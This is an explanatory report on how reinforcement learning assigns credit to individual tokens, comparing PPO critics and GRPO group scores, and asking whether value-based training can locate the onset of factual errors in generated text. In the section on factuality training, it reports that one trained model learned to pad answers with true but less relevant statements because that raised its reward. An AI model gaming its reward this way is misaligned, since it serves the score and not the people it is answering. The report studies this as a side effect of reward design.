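# Token-level credit assignment and whether value-based reinforcement learning can localize factual errors

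## How reinforcement learning assigns credit to tokens

Credit assignment is the problem of determining which of many actions contributed to a result that arrives only at the end. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, cite Marvin Minsky (1961) for the name and attribute the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward.

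Language models have made credit assignment a pressing problem again. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers often train it with a response-level reward, a single score for the finished answer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) reports that a typical answer in reasoning training has from 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, and counts 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 on dividing such a score among the tokens, steps or tool calls that led to it.

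Credit is hard to assign for factual errors because they tend to be short. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, had the model Qwen3-8B answer financial questions from supplied documents, and found that unsupported tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average. Yet when they sampled eight responses to each question, 94.7% of the groups contained at least one response with an error. A score for the whole response will therefore often penalize text that is nearly all correct. Value-based methods might help, because they train a second network to predict, at every point in a response, how well the response will turn out. If that prediction drops when the model writes something false, training could locate the false words without anyone having marked them.

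### A biography with one wrong year

For example, a model might write a short biography of an invented person, Ada Moreau. The only error is the year in the sentence "Ada Moreau was born in Lyon in 1947." She was born in 1943. A checker reads the finished biography and gives it a reward of 1 if every claim is true and 0 otherwise, so this biography gets 0. Good credit assignment would make "1947" less likely without changing the probability of "Lyon".

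Real models make this kind of mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave plausible answers, but none had the right title or year.

### Writing as a chain of decisions

To apply reinforcement learning to text, researchers treat each token as a decision. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the standard version in *Hista and Numca*. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The next state $s_{t+1}$ is the old prefix with the chosen token added, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The reward $r_t$ is zero at every step except the last,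 where it equals the score $R$ for the whole response. Rewards are not discounted, so a late reward counts as much as an early one.

In practice, training often includes a small penalty at each token for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced one of the two algorithms below, describes this penalty. The formulas for value are easier to read with the penalty set to zero.

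The value of a prefix is the reward to expect if the current policy carries on from there:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t]$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, the value of a prefix is the probability that the finished biography will contain no false claim. It depends on the policy as well as on the words. The prefix "Ada Moreau was born in Lyon in" has a high value for a model that reliably produces 1943 and a low value for one that guesses. With enough computing power, one can estimate the value by letting the model finish the same prefix many times and averaging the rewards. The result is called a sampled value, or Monte Carlo estimate.

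Write $Q_t$ for the expected reward after the model has also committed to the token $a_t$. The advantage of that token is the difference

$$A_t = Q_t - V^\pi(s_t)$$

so it measures how much better or worse the token is than the policy's average choice at that prefix. If one averages the advantages of all possible next tokens, weighted by how often the policy picks them, the result is zero. A token therefore earns praise only by comparison with what the model might have written in its place, and a true statement that the model was certain to make anyway earns none.

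There is another way to get at the same quantity, by comparing neighbouring prefixes:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

In a robotics task, the next state depends partly on chance, so $\delta_t$ equals the advantage only on average. In text, the token determines the next prefix, so with exact values $\delta_t$ equals each token's advantage. If the value falls from one prefix to the next, that fall is the negative advantage of the token between them. Most of the appeal of value-based methods comes from this identity.

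Training uses the advantage as a weight. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the usual estimate of the direction in which to move the parameters as

$$\hat{g} = \text{mean}\left(\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to the token $a_t$, $\nabla_\theta \log p_t$ is the change in parameters that would make that token more likely, $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of the token's advantage, and the mean runs over the sampled tokens. A positive $\hat{A}_t$ raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. In this setting, assigning credit means choosing $\hat{A}_t$ for each token.

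### Generalized advantage estimation

Nobody has the exact values. Value-based methods train a critic, a network that reads a prefix and predicts its value, and a critic can be wrong. One could trust it completely and use $\delta_t$ as the weight. Or one could mostly ignore it, wait for the actual score, and subtract the critic's prediction as a baseline. The 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues covers both, and everything in between, with one formula, generalized advantage estimation:

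$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

$T$ is the position of the last token, $l$ counts steps forward from the current one, $\gamma$ is the discount (1 here), and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. When $\lambda = 0$, only the first term remains, so the weight is the critic's one-step difference.

At $\lambda = 1$ the sum collapses. Suppose three tokens remain, counting the current one. The reward is zero until the end, and the value after the last token is zero by convention, so

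$$\hat{A}_t = [V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)] + [V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_{t+1})] + [R - V(s_{t+2})] = R - V(s_t)$$

For a response of any length, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final score minus the value of the prefix.

Ada Moreau's biography scored 0, so every token in it gets the weight $-V(s_t)$. This penalizes even the correct token "Lyon", and it penalizes tokens written while the biography still looked likely to score 1 more than tokens written after the mistake. Separating the correct tokens from the mistake takes many samples. Some biographies that say "Lyon" go on to say "1943" and score 1, so "Lyon" gets a positive weight in those, but "1947" never does because every biography containing it scores 0. Averaged over continuations, $R - V(s_t)$ equals the token's advantage, but a single response gives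 a very noisy estimate of it.

A $\lambda$ below 1 reduces that noise, but it lets errors in the critic bias the weights, and more data will not remove that bias. At $\lambda = 1$, the estimate moves the policy in the right direction on average, however bad the critic is. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default, the final score is multiplied by $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, by the time it reaches a token a hundred places from the end, so nearly all of that token's training signal comes from the critic. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) move $\lambda$ closer to 1 as the response gets longer, so that the actual outcome keeps a roughly fixed minimum share of the weight at the first token (14% in one of their settings).

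### PPO: a critic alongside the model

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the algorithm from the 2017 paper. It trains the policy and a critic together. For language models the policy maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

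The expectation is over prompts and the responses that an earlier copy of the model wrote to them. As before, $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives the token, and $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the earlier copy gave it. Their ratio $\rho_t$ measures how much more or less likely the token has become since then. $\hat{A}_t$ is the weight from generalized advantage estimation. The "clip" function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2, and the minimum selects the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so the objective never exceeds its unclipped value. If "1947" has a negative weight, making it less likely raises the objective until its probability has fallen by a fifth, after which lowering it further adds nothing from that sample.

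The critic, $V_\phi$, with its own parameters $\phi$, learns by minimizing the squared error between its prediction and a target. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, point out that when $\lambda = 1$ and there is no discount, the target is the same number $R$ at every token of the response. For the biography, the target is 0 after "Ada", "Lyon" and "1947" alike. The critic can still learn to tell these places apart, in principle, because the prediction with the least squared error is the average outcome for each prefix. Prefixes that end in "Lyon" lead sometimes to 1 and sometimes to 0, while those that contain "1947" lead only to 0, and a good enough critic would converge on the different averages. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) makes the general claim that a learned value function turns sparse outcome rewards into dense, token-level advantages. Exact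 prefixes rarely recur in training, though, so the critic has to generalize from similar ones, and both Chen and colleagues and Li, Yan and colleagues found critics in mathematics whose predictions barely changed within a response.

### GRPO: a group of responses and no critic

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* and drops the critic. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, which receive the scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is its score relative to the rest of the group:

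$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{mean}_i\;\text{mean}_t\left(C_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right)\right]$$

Here $C_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term, the minimum in the PPO objective, for token $t$ of response $i$. The inner mean runs over the tokens of one response, so it divides by that response's length, and the outer mean runs over the $G$ responses in the group. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

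Despite its subscript $t$, the advantage is the same for every token in a response, because nothing in its definition depends on $t$. Suppose the model writes four biographies of Moreau and only one is free of errors. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Every token of the correct biography gets a weight of +1.73. In the biography that says "1947", the year gets −0.58, and so do "Lyon", her name, the full stop and every other token. If all four biographies had contained errors, every weight would be zero and the group would not change what the model has learned about Moreau.

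*DeepSeekMath* gives two practical reasons for accepting such blunt credit: the critic is usually about as large as the policy, which adds substantial memory and compute, and it is hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a long chain of reasoning may later revise or contradict its early steps, so a partial response says little about the final score. It also reports that on the MATH benchmark, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ but nearly caught up at $\lambda = 1$, the setting that relies least on the critic. This comparison used one coding model on mathematics problems, so it cannot show that critics are never useful.

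Open-source developers largely stopped using critics after *DeepSeek-R1*, but interest in them has returned. Across more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control, mathematics and computer-terminal tasks, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally outperformed GRPO when each update used few responses, and that GRPO tended to catch up as the number grew. None of those tasks was about facts, and the runs measured the trained policy's performance, which a critic can improve by reducing noise without ever identifying the token at fault.

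### False to the world, or false to the document

In this report, a fabrication is a specific claim that is false or that the documents given to the model do not support. A claim can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates factuality, which is agreement with the world, from hallucination, which is disagreement with the model's input (intrinsic) or its training data (extrinsic). In one of its examples, a supplied document says that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model asked where the document says they were held hallucinates if it answers "Paris", even though that is true. In another example, a model whose training data stops in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host. That answer is out of date, but by the paper's definition it is not a hallucination.

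If the biographer of Ada Moreau is given a source document that wrongly says she was born in 1947, copying that year is faithful to the document but false, while writing the correct year, 1943, is true but unsupported. A checker with an encyclopedia would score the biography with 1947 as 0, and a checker with only the document would score the one with 1943 as 0. The value function depends on which checker supplies the reward, so the token "1947" can lower the value under the first checker and raise it under the second. *BALTO* uses the document as its standard. For simplicity, the rest of the Moreau example assumes no document and a checker who knows the true year.

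### The argument for finding errors through value

There is a direct way to give finer credit, which is to have a person or another model label the false tokens. That takes a checker able to find each error as well as notice that there is one. Value-based training promises the same result from whole-response scores alone, but only if four things are true:

1. **A fabrication has a definite beginning.** There must be some token at which the biography goes wrong, so that there is a right place for the blame. "1947" looks like the obvious candidate, though the model may have settled on giving an exact year, or on a wrong one, somewhat earlier.
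2. **Expected reward falls there.** Value has to be higher before the token than after it. If the model was going to get the year wrong whatever it wrote next, the value was already low when it reached "1947", and there is little left to lose.
3. **A critic trained only on response scores registers the fall.** The drop may exist in the exact values and be missing from the critic's predictions, and the policy learns from the predictions.
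4. **Making that token less likely makes the model more honest.** The probability taken from "1947" has to go somewhere. It may go to "1943", to "the 1940s" or to an admission that the year is unknown, and it may equally go to "1946".

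## What a single score for the whole response can teach

The usual complaint against response-level rewards is that they penalize true statements for appearing in the same response as a false one. In *BALTO*, Li and colleagues put this as an equation. Suppose response $i$ scored below its group's average, so its advantage $A_i$ is negative. Let $\mathcal{H}_i$ be the tokens that make claims unsupported and $\mathcal{F}_i$ the tokens of supported claims. The part of the update that comes from factual tokens is proportional to

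$$A_i\left(\sum_{t\in\mathcal{H}_i}\nabla_\theta\log p_t+\sum_{t\in\mathcal{F}_i}\nabla_\theta\log p_t\right)$$

The sum over $\mathcal{H}_i$ is the intended correction. The sum over $\mathcal{F}_i$ has the same negative multiplier, so it lowers the probability of true tokens too, and it usually has many more terms. In the financial answers studied, an average of 2.77% of tokens were unsupported (the median was 1.87%). At that average, a 500-token response has about 14 unsupported tokens and 486 others with the same weight. The errors were also concentrated where clean responses were scarce, with 76.6% of all hallucinations coming from groups in which at least five of the eight responses had errors.

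A single weight can also reinforce a mistake. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query that selects the wrong column. The query's other rewards outweigh the penalty for the error, so training makes the whole query more likely, including the wrong column.

A model learns from many thousands of responses, and the complaint looks weaker once their effects are added up, though it holds for any one response.

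### Why the average update is right

In the plainest form of policy gradient training, every token's weight is the score $R$ of the whole response. Fix a prefix $s_t$ and a token $a_t$, and average over all the ways the model might continue. The average of $R$ is then $Q_t$, by definition, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t]=\mathbb{E}[Q_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t]$$

The value $V(s_t)$ does not depend on which token comes next. At a given prefix, therefore,

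$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t\mid s_t]=V(s_t)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=V(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability, and the probabilities always sum to 1. Subtracting this zero from the previous line gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t]=\mathbb{E}[(Q_t-V(s_t))\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t]=\mathbb{E}[A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t]$$

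On average, a single score for the whole response moves the model in the same direction as the exact advantage of every token would. Finer credit only reduces the noise in the update. It cannot fix a bad reward, because even perfect credit would only make the model learn the same behavior sooner.

Less intuitively, a single score also penalizes true text that follows a mistake. Once Ada Moreau's biography says "1947", it will score 0 whatever comes next, so if the model then correctly says that she studied in Paris, "Paris" gets a penalty. That penalty affects training on this one response, but any other word in that place would have received the same penalty. Equal penalties on all the options cancel on average over many responses, for the same reason that $V(s_t)$ dropped out above.

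### Eight biographies

Suppose the model writes eight biographies that all begin "Ada Moreau was born in Lyon in". Four are correct, three give the wrong year, 1947, and one gives the right year but invents a prize. Subtracting the group's mean score of 0.5 from each biography's score gives every token in the correct biographies a weight of +0.5 and every token in the others a weight of −0.5.

| Token | Correct biographies containing it | Incorrect biographies containing it | Sum of weights |
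|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| "1943" | 4 | 1 | +1.5 |
| "1947" | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |

The same words precede "Lyon" every time, so its eight gradients are identical and cancel exactly. The true year takes one undeserved penalty and still comes out well ahead. (Each response contributes to the mean that it is compared with, which shrinks the expected update by an eighth but leaves its direction alone.)

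In real groups, a true phrase can be rewarded or penalized by chance. Suppose the phrase appears in half of all biographies, whether or not they contain an error. In a group with four correct and four incorrect biographies, it appears equally often on both sides only 27% of the time. Otherwise, it receives a net reward or penalty. The typical size of this accidental weight is 0.09 per response, compared with 0.19 for the deserved penalty on "1947". In a group with one correct and one incorrect biography, the accidental weight is 0.18, about as large as the penalty, and in a balanced group of 64 it falls to 0.03. A biography contains dozens of such phrases, so in small groups some of them will be substantially penalized by chance.

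### Where the cancellation fails

The model learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same score, and such groups can be common. If a model has a 10% chance of writing a biography without errors, all eight attempts in a group will fail 43% of the time. At 5%, they will all fail 66% of the time. A critic has an advantage here because it might have learned from other prompts to tell how early each failed biography went wrong.

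GRPO also departs from the plain policy gradient by dividing each response's weight by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes how much each prompt counts. With four correct responses out of eight, the division doubles the weights, and with one correct it triples them. This shifts training towards prompts the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so training no longer follows the gradient of the average reward.

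Dividing by length makes credit assignment in the example worse. Suppose the correct biographies have 200 tokens and the incorrect ones 100. Each "Lyon" in a correct biography then counts half as much as each "Lyon" in an incorrect one, so the model learns to avoid the word even though it is accurate. If the incorrect biographies are longer, "Lyon" gets undeserved credit and the penalty on "1947" shrinks.

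Clipping can also upset the balance, but only when developers reuse a batch. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) point out in *DelTA* that clipping has no effect on the first update, when every probability ratio is still 1. In later updates, it can remove one of two weights that would otherwise cancel. If "Lyon" has become more than 20% more likely since the model generated the batch, clipping discards its positive weights and keeps the negative ones.

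The push on a token also depends on the token's own probability. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) shows that, under a simplified GRPO loss, the direct push on a sampled token's logit is $\hat{A}_t(1-p_t)$. A token with a probability of 99% gets a fiftieth of the push on one with a probability of 50%. Much of the true text in a response consists of tokens the model was nearly certain to write, so the harm to it is smaller than a count of tokens suggests. The same factor also weakens the correction to a false year that the model is sure of.

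### Hidden credit in practice

Cheng, Huang and colleagues looked for this cancellation in models learning mathematics in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026). They compared each token's probability before and after a single GRPO update. For nearly half the tokens, the probability moved in the direction opposite to the sign of the token's advantage, and the proportions that rose and fell were about the same in right answers as in wrong ones. The pattern largely disappeared when they trained on right answers alone.

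Their explanation is that tokens share parameters, so a push on one moves others. To a first approximation, the change in token $j$'s log-probability is

$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\left(A_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2+\sum_{k\neq j}A_k\,g_j\cdot g_k\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $g_j$ is the gradient of $\log p_j$. The product $g_j\cdot g_k$ is large mainly when $j$ and $k$ are the same word and the model was unsure of both. A word that occurs in right and wrong answers therefore receives opposing pushes from its other occurrences. What survives is a covariance: a feature gains if it is more common in responses with a high advantage, and gains nothing if it is equally common everywhere.

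Cheng and colleagues tested whether the surviving pushes reflect credit by using sampling to estimate values with and without each chosen token. Tokens that the update had boosted had higher values than those it had suppressed, in both right and wrong answers. The difference was small, on the order of thousandths of the reward. It grew as they increased the batch size from 16 to 96 and the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 8. It shrank or reversed when nearly all responses had the same score.

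They then changed the batching, keeping each prompt's responses in one update and balancing right answers against wrong ones. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary training run had collapsed, but only from 49.1% to 50.8% for the more stable Qwen3-4B-Base.

Fabrications may behave differently from errors in mathematics. A model that does not know when Moreau was born might write 1947 in one biography, 1946 in another and 1951 in a third. Each false year would then appear only once, so its penalty would not build up through repetition, while the penalties on the true words around it would still cancel out over many occurrences.

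Zhang and colleagues are less confident that the gradients from shared tokens cancel enough. They describe the update as the difference between the average token gradient from responses with positive advantages and the average from those with negative advantages. Tokens common to both, such as formatting and names from the question, can outweigh the rarer tokens that distinguish good responses from bad. Subtraction would remove the common part if it were identical on both sides, so the dispute is about how much remains in batches of practical size.

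The DelTA method gives more weight to tokens whose gradients resemble their own side's average more than the other side's. The weights vary only between 0.8 and 1.2. Even so, Qwen3-8B-Base trained with DelTA averaged 28.40% on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 22.95% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and 25.14% with the best rival method. Training on only the half of the tokens that DelTA ranked highest worked better than training on all of them. A random half did about as well as all the tokens, and the bottom half made training collapse. This is good evidence that weighting all tokens equally leaves harmful noise in the update, at least in mathematics.

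Rare tokens can also dominate training updates. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) cites work in which their large gradients overshadowed updates to likely tokens. A guessed year is often a rare token, so this imbalance could strengthen the penalty on a fabrication, but also on any unusual true detail nearby.

### Training for factuality with one score

Two projects have applied GRPO to factual writing, each with a single score per response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their automatic checker, VeriScore, splits a response into claims and looks for support in web search results. If it finds $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward is

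$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

The indicator term is 1 when a language model rates the response above one from a reference model, and badly formatted responses get −1. Because $F/(T+1)$ is a fraction, responses that all contain errors can still get different scores. The training drops GRPO's division by length and by standard deviation. It makes only one update per batch, so clipping never takes effect, and it uses small groups of four responses.

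On six benchmarks, the average share of claims with support rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supported claims per response rose from 23.5 to 29.0, while unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.8. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement, because earlier training on selected example answers had already raised the share to 55.9%. But that training had also cut supported claims to 17.5 per response. GRPO then raised them to 29.0, whereas punishing true text indiscriminately would have reduced them.

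The choice of reward strongly affected the results. With the preference term removed and a small reward for detail added, precision reached 74.5%, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. The model had learned to pad its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model's answer about the lawyer Leon Wildes contained little about him, followed by correct facts about immigration law. Finer-grained credit assignment would not have prevented this, because those statements raised the reward.

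Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a blunter score in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A response gets 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between it and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-8B with standard GRPO, including both divisions. Averaged over two benchmarks of long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. On biographies, the model went from 30.0 claims per response to 13.6, and nearly all of the drop was in incorrect claims, since correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

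On short-answer questions, the model learned to abstain because the reward treats "I don't know" as free of error. It declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to guess anyway, it did about as well as before training (20.6% against 20.2%), so it had not forgotten the answers.

The 2026 version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adds a theoretical reason for this selectivity. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model, the ideal policy gives a response $y$ the probability

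$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every response without errors is multiplied by the same factor, so their probabilities relative to one another stay as they were. This does not protect detail, however. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a response with two claims is free of errors 81% of the time and one with thirty only 4% of the time. Favouring error-free responses therefore favours short ones, and Chen, Asai and colleagues did find that the model wrote overly short answers when the drift penalty was too weak.

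Other researchers have had mixed results with these rewards. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested both on five benchmarks as baselines for their own method. Their measure combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
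| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The gains on Llama are substantial, but Qwen3-8B barely improved, even on biographies, where it scored 39.90 before training and 40.05 with the binary reward. The choice of measure does not easily explain this, since cutting false claims while keeping the true ones should raise the combined score. Luo and colleagues had a rival method to promote and used a different model, GPT-5, to check claims, so the disagreement is unresolved. Neither of the original projects compared a single score with finer credit based on the same judgments. Li and colleagues did, and found that token labels from a fact checker produced more faithful answers.

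## Where a fabrication begins

Value-based training can find the token where a fabrication begins only if such a token exists. In Ada Moreau's biography, assigning the error to "1947" would teach the model something different from assigning it to an earlier word that committed the model to that year, or to giving a year at all.

### Span, onset and commitment

The error span is the text that makes a claim false, here "1947", and the onset is its first token. A fact checker can find both without access to the model. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), annotators mark the smallest pieces of text that would have to change for the response to agree with its source.

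The commitment point depends on the model as well as the text. At each point in the text, there is some probability that the model's continuation will give Moreau's birth year as 1947. The commitment point is the token that takes this probability past a high threshold, say 90%, provided it then stays above the threshold until the year appears. If the model puts only 5% on 1947 until then and spreads the rest over other years, it commits only when it writes the year. If the probability was already 99% at the end of the prompt, the model committed before writing anything, and no token in the biography is the commitment point.

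The model also makes an earlier choice about whether to give a date at all. It could have ended the sentence after "Ada Moreau was born in Lyon", but adding "in" more or less committed it to giving a date. If it has no good information about the date, it is now likely to be wrong, even before it picks a year. Making "in" less likely favours leaving the year out, whereas reducing the probability of "1947" favours other years.

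Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured how far commitment can run ahead of an answer. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write five lines with the verdict at the end. At every token before the verdict they computed

$$\ell_t=\log P(\text{yes}\mid s_t)-\log P(\text{no}\mid s_t)$$

where each $P$ is the probability of giving that verdict immediately. They counted the model as committed once $\ell_t$ was at least 2 in either direction, which means odds of about 88 to 12, and the favoured answer no longer changed. On average this happened 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict, and 31 tokens before it in a second task that compared two sums. The model made mistakes in the second task, and it had settled on eight of its wrong answers an average of 19 tokens ahead.

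The experiment used yes-or-no arithmetic questions and measured the answer the model would give immediately, which may differ from its answer after more reasoning. It still shows that a model can settle on a wrong answer a sentence before the first false word.

### Where annotators put the onset

Many models split "1947" into several tokens, some into single digits and others into groups of up to three digits. If the model writes single digits, then "1", "9" and "4" all match the true year, 1943, and the smallest-change rule puts the onset of the error at "7". An annotator who marks the whole year puts it at "1", and training on that label would make the true year less likely too. Names raise the same problem. A model that answers "Adam Levine" when the right answer is "Adam Smith" goes wrong at "Levine", but an annotator may well mark the full name.

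*Enoki* (2026) reports that annotators frequently select a whole phrase that contains the error, including words that are not wrong. Annotators also disagree with one another. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) examined a set of image descriptions in which three people had marked the hallucinated text. Of the characters marked by anyone, 80% to 86% were marked by only one of the three.

Annotators disagree partly about which claims are wrong and partly about where each error starts and ends. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a team re-marked the English examples from a competition on finding hallucinated spans. Its marks overlapped the official ones by 0.43, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical spans). The team suspected that it had checked claims against different references and followed different guidelines. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) reports a higher overlap of 0.83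 for answers to questions in Arabic, but its reviewers were checking spans that experts had already marked, which makes agreement easier than starting from unmarked text.

Clear guidelines can help annotators mark fairly exactly where a wrong year or name begins. But the labels in existing datasets are often several tokens off, which adds noise to any experiment that measures what happens at the onset.

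### Uncertainty at the first false token

If an error has a definite beginning, the model's probabilities might show where it is. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, looked for this in RAGTruth, a collection of model responses written from supplied documents, with the unsupported text marked by people. They recomputed the next-token probabilities of four older models, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, and tested how well simple measures of uncertainty separate unsupported tokens from supported ones.

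The best measure was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For the first token of an unsupported span, it reached an AUROC of nearly 0.8. AUROC is the probability that a random unsupported token scores higher than a random supported one, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. For later tokens in the same spans, the AUROC was barely above 0.5, probably because the first false token makes the rest predictable. For example, a model may be unsure which city to name, but after it writes the first part of "Marseille", the rest is nearly certain.

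The figure of 0.8 probably overstates how well entropy detects false claims. Snel and Oh compared the first false tokens with all supported tokens, many of which fall in the middle of a phrase. True claims also begin with a choice of name or number, so entropy may partly be detecting the start of any claim, true or false. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it looks only at the first tokens of answers to short factual questions. Across 16 models, entropy at that token separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85. Uncertainty at the start of a claim therefore helps predict whether the claim is true, though not by much for some models.

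It is harder to catch an onset while the model is still writing. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, trained detectors on RAGTruth that read a response token by token and raise an alarm when the text seems to have become unsupported. Their inputs included token probabilities and automatic judgments of whether one text supports or contradicts another. Itkin tuned the detectors to give one false alarm per 100 supported tokens, on average, and compared their speed on the first error in each response:

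| Detector | Onsets caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 31% | 31 tokens |
| Nonlinear, one token at a time | 40% | 18 tokens |
| Recurrent network | 30% | 13 tokens |
| Recurrent network with accumulated evidence | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

The recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier tokens, detected onsets fastest but missed more than two-thirds of them. An unsupported span lasts about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm often came after the model had finished the false claim. Counting every missed onset as the longest possible delay raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

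This lag is a weakness of the detectors and does not mean that the onsets are vague. Itkin estimates that an ideal detector with the same inputs could react in about 1.3 tokens. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) also reports a sharp onset and a slow detector. Over 1,136 spans, the language model's entropy jumped from 1.18 to 1.66 at the first token, while the detector's estimated probability of an error rose gradually from 0.45 just before the onset to 0.65 at position 20. Detectors that use the model's internal activations may do better. If a critic had a similar lag, its value would drop too late, and training would penalize any true text that followed the error.

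### A right first token and a wrong answer

An answer can also start correctly and then go wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, put 3,000 short factual questions to each of nine instruction-tuned models, which are models trained to follow requests. The models had between 0.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers listed the first tokens of every accepted form of the right answer and added up the probabilities that the model gave them:

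$$P_{\text{mass}}=\sum_{v\in S}\pi_\theta(v\mid s_1)$$

Here $S$ is the set of acceptable first tokens and $s_1$ is the prompt. A wrong answer counted as a commitment failure if $P_{\text{mass}}$ was at least 0.2. These failures made up 16% of the wrong answers from the smallest models and 47% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. A stricter threshold of 0.4 lowers the range to 7% to 37%, but the share still grows with model size.

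In about a fifth of these failures, the first token was wrong. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and the model gave a total probability of 0.50 to "Saint", "St" and other acceptable beginnings. The most likely single token was "Mos", with 0.31. The researchers always had the model take the most likely token, so it started with "Mos". In reinforcement learning, the model usually samples tokens according to their probabilities, so it would have started this answer correctly about half the time.

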